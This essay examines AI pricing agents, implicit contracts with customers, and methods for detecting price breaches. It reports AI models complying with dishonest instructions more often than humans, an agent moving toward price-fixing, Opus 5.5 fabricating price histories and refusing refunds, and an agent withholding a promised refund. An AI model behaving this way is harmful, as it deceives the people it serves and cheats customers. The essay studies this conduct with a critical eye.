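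People who delegate may choose such a sentence because it lets them avoid asking for anything dishonest. Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported it themselves, and others had a machine report it. Depending on their group, those who delegated gave the machine explicit rules, chose examples for it to learn from, or set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

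Nearly everyone was honest when they reported die rolls themselves, and most people stayed honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow. The large majority cheated when they could give the machine a goal instead, since they could ask for maximum profit without stating that a two should become a six. Similarly, a retailer can tell its pricing agent to maximize revenue without ever writing "charge stranded customers more".

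In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or an AI model to carry out. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the models complied far more often than the humans. Many of the humans refused even though obeying would have earned them more. This compliance removes the safeguard that Shleifer and Summers saw in managers who keep their word.

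Köbis and colleagues also tested instructions meant to prevent cheating. General appeals to honesty reduced cheating less than an explicit ban on misreporting in the specific task, and the ban worked best when placed next to the user's request. Such a ban is hard to write for implicit contracts, because a firm can forbid a specific breach only if it has noticed that the promise exists. The die-roll experiments also involved no customer or continuing relationship, so they measure willingness to cheat but not how anyone weighs a cheated partner's later response.

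### Dealing with the same partner again

The Arena comes closer to a continuing relationship, because the agents run neighbouring machines for a simulated year and can make deals with one another. They sometimes agree to stop undercutting each other's prices. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 of these truces, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. Opus 5 at one point identified price fixing as a possible violation of American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

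An unwritten truce between sellers comes at customers' expense, so customers gain when an agent breaks it. An agent that kept every informal understanding would serve its suppliers well but could harm shoppers. Customers need an agent that can tell which understandings deserve to be kept. Opus 5.5 only partly did this, because it refused to collude but kept refusing refunds.

Researchers have also tested models in the simpler repeated games that economists use to study cooperation. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating in any one round but both do better if they keep cooperating. GPT-4 cooperated until its partner cheated once, then never cooperated again, even if the partner went back to cooperating. It became more forgiving when told that the other player sometimes made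 mistakes.

The threat to stop cooperating for good can hold a relational contract together, but a late delivery or a wrongly priced item can look like cheating, and a partner who never forgives will end a profitable relationship over an error. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a prisoner's dilemma leaves out much of what matters in a job. A gift-exchange game, in which an employer first offers generous pay and the worker then decides how much effort to give in return, would be closer to a real job.

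### When the customer has an agent too

Okun's hotel guest stays loyal partly because comparing hotel prices takes time and effort. A shopping agent can compare them in seconds. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 simulated choices between products. The agents relied heavily on customer ratings, and when two products had the same rating, price became nearly decisive. An agent therefore shops like a guest who buys Okun's card of hotel rates before every trip.

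This should protect customers who have alternatives, because a shop that raises its price above a rival's loses the sale at once. But it could leave a stranded customer worse off. The regular in the earlier example brings in $5 a week and could be overcharged by $20 today. If her agent switches shops so readily that she has only an even chance of returning in any given week, the weight d is at most 0.5 and d/(1 − d) is at most 1. The shop then loses at most $5 even if overcharging her drives her away for certain, so it gains by taking the $20.

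If both sides use agents, people could also lose the direct dealings in which they notice how a firm treats them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold goods for their users over Slack without consulting them once the market had opened. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, one of which led to real exchanges. These one-off sales reveal more about how agents bargain than about how they treat regular customers, but users who never see a negotiation cannot object to it.

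Ratings could replace some of the lost loyalty, since the shopping agents gave them so much weight. A stranded customer who is overcharged may never have come back to the shop anyway, but her one-star review can turn away thousands of other people's agents. That works only if she realizes she was overcharged and says so, and if the shop's own agent doesn't fabricate reviews the way Opus 5.5 fabricated price histories.

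## How could a breach be detected?

A customer who pays $6 for something that cost $5 last week can't tell from the price alone whether the shop has broken an unwritten promise, because the shop's own costs may have risen by a dollar. To find out, somebody needs to compare many prices or pay offers, learn why they were set at those levels, and establish what people had expected. Regulators, researchers, workers and the firm can each do part of this.

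### Costs against demand

Under dual entitlement, a shop may raise its price because its costs have gone up, but not because more people want the goods. A regression can test whether a shop behaves this way by finding the values of a, b and g that best fit

change in price = a + b × (change in cost) + g × (change in demand)

Here b is how many dollars the price moves when the cost moves by a dollar, g is how much the price moves when demand moves by 1%, and a is any steady drift in the price. Kahneman and colleagues predicted that prices respond more to costs than to demand, so b should be close to 1 and g close to 0. The analyst needs prices, unit costs and a measure of demand from before and after the firm adopted the software.

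Suppose an umbrella shop shows this pattern.

| Change in unit cost | Change in visitors | Price change before software | Price change after software |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$1 | None | +$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| None | +20% | None | +$0.80 |
| +$1 | +20% | +$1.00 | +$1.80 |

Before the shop adopts the software, b is 1 and g is 0. Afterwards b is still 1, but g is four cents for every 1% increase in visitors, and this new response to demand is a warning sign. Real data are much noisier, and the method works only if costs and demand sometimes move separately. If wholesale prices rose every time it rained, a regression couldn't show whether the shop was responding to costs or to demand.

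The Canadian surveys suggest that the regression should use the cost of the item itself, not the firm's total costs. Respondents thought it fair for a firm to pass on only the losses that came from the transaction at hand. They thought it unfair for a landlord to raise the rent to replace income lost elsewhere, but 62% accepted a higher rent in one of two otherwise identical buildings because its foundation had cost more. Respondents also minded an unjustified increase less when competitors had raised their prices first, which is a reason to include rivals' prices in the regression.

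Visitor numbers or rainfall are better measures of demand than sales, because price affects sales. A shop that cuts its price will sell more, and an analyst who regresses price on sales would wrongly conclude that the shop lowers its price when demand rises. Some costs, such as overtime, also rise with demand. An analyst who leaves out these costs may mistake a price increase that covers them for profiteering.

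The method fails where people already accept moving prices, as they do for flights. An airline will have a large g, but that breaks no promise if passengers expect it. An analyst can only check whether g has grown beyond what people were used to. Kahneman and colleagues describe ski hotels that charge more in peak weeks but still don't have enough rooms to meet demand. One explanation in the industry was "If you gouge them at Christmas, they won't be back in March." Guests at such hotels seem to accept a seasonal increase up to a point. Software that charged the highest price that would still fill the hotel at Christmas might break that understanding, even though the hotel's prices have always followed demand.

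Discounts also complicate detection. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the web data company Decodo said that about half of the American price changes it recorded in 2025 were decreases. A shop that cuts prices when it is quiet can have the same g as one that adds a surcharge when it is busy, though customers resent the surcharge more. The analyst should therefore compare each shop's prices with its old ones and estimate g separately for busy and quiet periods.

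### Prices that rise with loyalty

Detecting a breach in personalized pricing requires comparing customers. One measure is the loyalty gradient, which is how much the price rises with each extra year a customer has stayed, holding the cost of serving that customer fixed. Calculating it requires each customer's price, cost of service and starting date.

Suppose an insurer charges a first-year customer £360 for a policy that costs £350 to provide, and a fifth-year customer £440 for a policy that costs £370. Higher costs explain £20 of the £80 price difference. The remaining £60, spread over four extra years, is a gradient of £15 per year of loyalty. The British regulator could document the loyalty penalty because it had insurers' own records.

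Comparing prices with the firm's predictions of who will leave is a more precise test than comparing them with length of relationship. If two tenants rent identical flats and the one with a 95% chance of renewing pays more than the one with a 60% chance, the landlord may be charging for dependence. But outsiders rarely have access to such predictions, and a firm may make them for another purpose, such as forecasting empty flats.

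Comparing what new and existing customers pay at a single point in time can hide a loyalty penalty. Suppose a firm randomly quotes half of its new customers £400 and the other half £440, and never changes anybody's price. Each year 10% of the first half leave and 30% of the second. After three years, 73% of the first half remain but only 34% of the second, so the remaining customers pay about £413 on average, while new customers pay £420. The firm seems to offer a £7 loyalty discount, and the same effect could mask a real penalty of that size. An analyst can avoid the problem by following the same people from one renewal to the next.

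A price that jumps once after a customer's first year and then stays level may reflect only the end of an introductory discount, which people tend to tolerate. A price that keeps climbing while costs stay the same is harder to excuse.

For workers, the warning sign is lower pay for people who depend more on the job or accept more of the firm's offers. As with the American drivers' records, data on completed jobs alone can't show whether this is happening, so the analyst also needs data on the offers that workers refused.

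### A year with a holdout group

Neither comparison shows whether the new terms leave the firm better off. A firm can find that out by keeping a randomly chosen holdout group of customers or workers on the old terms for a year and comparing them with everyone else. Both groups face the same economy, weather and competitors, so any difference between them should come only from the new terms or chance.

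The groups have to be large because most people stay anyway. If p is the share who leave on the old terms and r the share who leave on the new ones, each group needs about

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)]/(r − p)²

people. The number 7.85 combines two conventions. One is 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when the new terms make no difference. The other is 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To see exit rise from 5% to 6%, a firm needs about 8,150 people in each group. To see it rise from 5% to 5.5%, it needs about 31,200. Bigger effects take far fewer. In the catalogue experiment, where the share of customers who stopped ordering was 27% in one group and 34% in the other, about 675 people per group would have been enough.

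A chain with 500 workers can't realistically detect a one-point rise in quitting. It would do better to track something that varies every week, such as lateness or sales per hour.

#### Telling a mistake from a profitable breach

Suppose each customer on the old terms brings in $100 of margin a year, 5% of customers leave at the end of each year, and the firm values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. A customer is then worth $100/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about $690. On the new terms, 6% leave each year, so a customer is worth the new annual margin divided by 1 − 0.94 × 0.9.

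| Terms | Margin per year | Value of a customer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | $100 | $690 | |
| New, small gain | $104 | $675 | Mistaken breach |
| New, large gain | $110 | $714 | Profitable breach |

A firm that looked only at the first year's margin would adopt the new terms in both cases. Counting later years, it needs a margin of at least $106 to gain from the change.

Detecting a breach takes less evidence than classifying it. If the firm has 8,150 people in each group and measures a one-point rise in exit, the true rise could plausibly be from 0.3 to 1.7 points. The margin the firm needs to break even is then between about $102 and $111, a range that includes both of the new margins in the table. The firm would know that its new terms were driving people away, but not whether the terms were worth it. Quadrupling the size of both groups would halve the uncertainty.

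The answer also depends on what happens after the year ends. If exit returns to 5% in the second year, a customer on the $104 terms is worth about $711, and the apparent mistake is profitable. In field experiments, vending-machine customers came back over the months after a price increase, but the catalogue firm's best customers were still buying less after 28 months. A year is long enough to cover most annual renewals, but if the exit rate is still changing in the twelfth month, the firm should keep measuring.

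These experiments also show that counting departures alone can miss the damage. The catalogue firm's losses were far larger among its best customers, and Gap's steadier schedules kept experienced staff without changing overall turnover. A holdout test should therefore record who leaves and how much the others buy or produce. It should report these results separately for people with few alternatives, because the average may look excellent when customers who can't leave pay more.

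#### When the two groups meet

If a firm tests new terms on only some customers, they may discover that others are paying a different price, and the test can then cause the anger it was supposed to measure. Keeping whole shops on the old terms reduces that risk, but customers of the same shop share a manager and a neighbourhood, so each extra person adds less information. Suppose each shop has 200 customers and 1% of the variation in who leaves comes from differences between shops. The firm then needs almost three times as many customers (1 + 199 × 0.01) as it would if it assigned them individually. To detect a rise from 5% to 6% in the share who leave, it would need about 24,400 customers, or 122 shops, in each group.

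Regulators can ask for the results of tests that firms have already run. California's attorney general did something close to this in January 2026, when he sent businesses letters about individualized prices and asked about any experiments they had undertaken, according to the law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026). A firm that kept charging more after its own test showed that captive customers were bearing the cost could hardly claim that the breach was accidental.

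### Audits by shoppers and workers

Outsiders can test for personalized prices by having many people look up the same item at the same time and from the same place. Otherwise, ordinary dynamic pricing could explain the differences.

Detecting a breach can require recruiting many more volunteers than end up in the analysis. According to James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, the Instacart study's analysis included only 193 of its 437 volunteers, and the study couldn't show why their prices differed.

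Repeating the check can narrow down the cause. Suppose 200 shoppers look up an item on five days. If the site showed a higher price to a new random half of them each day, about one in 32, or six shoppers, would see the higher price all five times. If 60 do, the site is consistently showing some people higher prices. But it may have randomly assigned shoppers to fixed test groups, so this consistency doesn't prove that it used personal data.

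To test whether prices depend on a customer's past behavior, auditors need accounts that differ in one respect. They could create 100 accounts that always buy at once and 100 that always hesitate over expensive items. Suppose 70 of the first group and 50 of the second see the higher price. If the seller assigned prices at random, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time. Auditors who test twenty such traits at the 5% significance level should expect about one to look significant by chance even if none affects prices, so they need to repeat any positive result with new accounts.

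If a test using new accounts finds no difference in treatment, that is weaker evidence than finding one. New accounts lack the years of purchases that a real customer has, so a system that exploits long histories might treat them all alike. Real customers have those histories, but they differ from one another in dozens of ways, so it is hard to tell what caused any gap in their treatment.

Workers can pool records of their pay in the same way, as British Uber drivers did with the trip data they obtained from the company. The most useful records for testing whether pay is personalized would cover every offer, including refused ones, with its time, place and recipient.

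Without those details, even a large pool can mislead. Suppose an app offers a delivery to one courier for $8, to a second for $9 if the first refuses, and to a third for $10 if the second also refuses. Records of completed jobs will show the third courier earning more for the same work, although anyone in her place in the queue would have received the same offer. With the full sequence of offers, researchers could check whether the app keeps putting the same couriers first in the queue, where the pay is lowest.

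People who join an audit often have a grievance, so their average pay may not be typical. This matters less for a comparison of matched offers, because a grievance doesn't explain why two people received different offers for the same job at the same moment.

### What did people expect beforehand?

Regressions and audits can show that a price responds to demand or to a person's data, but not that anyone expected otherwise, and without a prior expectation there is no breach. A survey can provide evidence of that expectation. It should preferably be done before the firm changes its terms, because afterwards angry customers may exaggerate how certain they had been, and others may already have got used to the new terms.

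The survey has to ask what people expect separately from what they think is fair. Kahneman and colleagues did this in a story about Mr. Green, a gardener who pays two workers $7 an hour and learns that equally good workers would accept $6. When his business was doing well, 25% of respondents said it would be fair to replace the workers or bargain their pay down, but 49% guessed that he would try to reduce his labour costs. A wage cut by Mr. Green would therefore be a weak example of a broken understanding, even though most people would think it unfair.

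Customers' wishes can also differ from their expectations. James cites a September 2025 Consumer Reports survey of 2,240 American adults. Of those who had used Instacart in the previous year, 72% did not want it to charge people different prices for any reason. This is good evidence of what customers would object to, but someone can oppose a practice because they expect it to happen.

Survey questions also need to be about a particular firm. Most respondents in the Canadian surveys doubted that a mechanic would save a regular customer money on a repair, but when others were asked about their own garage, 88% believed it would treat a regular customer fairly. A survey about mechanics in general would have missed most of the trust people had in their own mechanic.

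For pricing software, a concrete survey question such as "If it rains tomorrow, what will this umbrella cost?" is probably better than one about fairness. The survey can then ask whether people compare prices elsewhere, which would help to show whether they relied on that expectation. A random sample of about 1,070 customers gives a percentage to within three points. Somebody would still have to decide how many people must share an expectation before it counts as an implicit contract, and whether, for example, 60% of customers expecting a steady price is enough.

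This evidence matters legally too, since the FTC's proposed policy on personalized pricing depends on what consumers reasonably expect. The FTC believes consumers expect prices to change with supply and demand but not with their browsing or buying history. The claim about supply and demand is plausible for flights but seems much less plausible for milk, given how people have reacted to the idea of surge pricing in supermarkets. A survey of shoppers could test it.

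### Reading the objective and the limits

Someone with access to the pricing system can look for problems before any customer overpays. The main things to examine are what the system maximizes and over how many weeks, which data it uses, which limits it must obey, and how often staff override it.

The kind of breach to expect depends on the pricing system's objective. A system that optimizes over a few weeks is likely to make mistaken breaches, whereas one that maximizes lifetime value is more likely to make profitable ones unless a limit prevents them.

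An auditor can go further and run the system twice on the same case, changing only one input. Suppose a rent system recommends $2,000 a month for a flat when the tenant has a 60% chance of renewing, and $2,040 when the chance is 95%. The system is then charging the tenant an extra $40 a month for being unlikely to move. Because only one input changed, this test establishes the cause with certainty, which an outside audit cannot do.

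But removing the renewal prediction might not solve the problem, because the system could infer much the same thing from how long the tenant has lived there or how far away she works. The auditor also has to test those inputs and combinations of them.

Limits can also be weaker than they look. A rule that no price may rise by more than 10% a day still lets a price almost double in a week. An auditor should calculate the largest increase the rules allow over a month or a year, and compare the written rules with the settings in use.

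An auditor can learn less from the instructions when the agent is based on a language model. In the vending simulations, agents with the same instruction to maximize a bank balance behaved very differently, and one withheld a refund it had promised. An auditor would have to read the agent's messages and check what it did, and should repeat the tests whenever the firm changes the model.

### The FTC's orders to nine companies

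On October 28, 2026, the FTC (2026) began an inquiry that could provide some of this inside evidence. It ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay: the airlines Delta, United and JetBlue; the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft; the delivery companies DoorDash and Instacart; and the retailers Target and Walmart.

The companies must give the FTC information that lets it assess whether the price of a ticket, ride, delivery or other product varies from person to person, for reasons such as loyalty program membership or analysis of personal data. The FTC is also examining whether ride-hailing and delivery companies base pay offers on workers' personal data, such as their phone use or their history of accepting jobs, according to *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (Durbin, 2026). Smalley reports that these companies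 must also document the "inputs, tools and procedures" they use to adjust pay and prices.

The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, and it has not accused any of the nine companies of breaking the law. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to respond, so no response is due before December 12, 2026. On October 29, James reported that the FTC had announced no findings against the companies and had set no public timetable for releasing any. The FTC plans to publish a study eventually, according to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Orders Walmart, Uber, Delta and Six Other Companies to Hand Over* (2026).

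An earlier inquiry shows why it matters who receives such orders. In July 2024 the FTC sent its *Order to File a Special Report* (2024) to eight intermediaries, including McKinsey, Accenture and the pricing-software company Revionics, and also gave them 45 days to respond. The agency released preliminary findings in January 2025, but its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, closed the inquiry and said he would not release the full results. The FTC now says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" because the intermediaries sold tools and didn't set the prices. The new orders go to companies that set prices or pay, although Instacart says the retailers it serves set the prices on its site.

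Some of the nine companies have already denied personalizing prices, but their statements differ in scope. Delta repeated its earlier denial, Durbin reports, and JetBlue said all its customers have access to the same fares. Walmart had earlier ruled out using personal information to set prices at all. Target made a narrower statement, saying only that it doesn't use such information to *raise* prices. A shop could truthfully say that while giving coupons to everyone except the customers least likely to leave. Instacart also addressed pay, which it said depends only on job-related criteria such as distance, the number of items and the expected shopping time.

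The FTC could check these statements by asking for individual prices and offers, along with the data behind them, and having the companies rerun their systems with the personal data changed. Descriptions of inputs and procedures alone would show what data a system can use, but not how much that data changes anyone's price. The inquiry covers only differences between people, so it won't reveal whether a retailer has started to charge everyone more on busy afternoons.

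The FTC's policy on personalized pricing was still a draft when the agency issued the orders. According to Durbin, the agency had extended the deadline for public comments to November 21. Evidence from the nine companies could help the FTC decide which practices to pursue, but it would still need to establish what the companies' customers and workers had expected.

| Method | Who can run it | What it can prove |
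|---|---|---|
| Costs against demand | The firm, or a regulator or researcher with cost data | Prices began to follow demand after automation |
| Loyalty gradient | The firm, or a regulator with individual records | People who stay, or are unlikely to leave, get worse terms at the same cost |
| Year-long holdout group | The firm | The new terms drove people away and, with a large enough sample, whether they paid |
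| Outside audit | Shoppers, workers, journalists and researchers | People got different prices or offers at the same moment |
| Survey before the change | Anyone who can reach a random sample of customers or workers | People had an expectation that the new terms would break |
| Reading and rerunning the system | The firm, or a regulator or auditor with access | Which inputs change a price or pay offer, and which limits apply |
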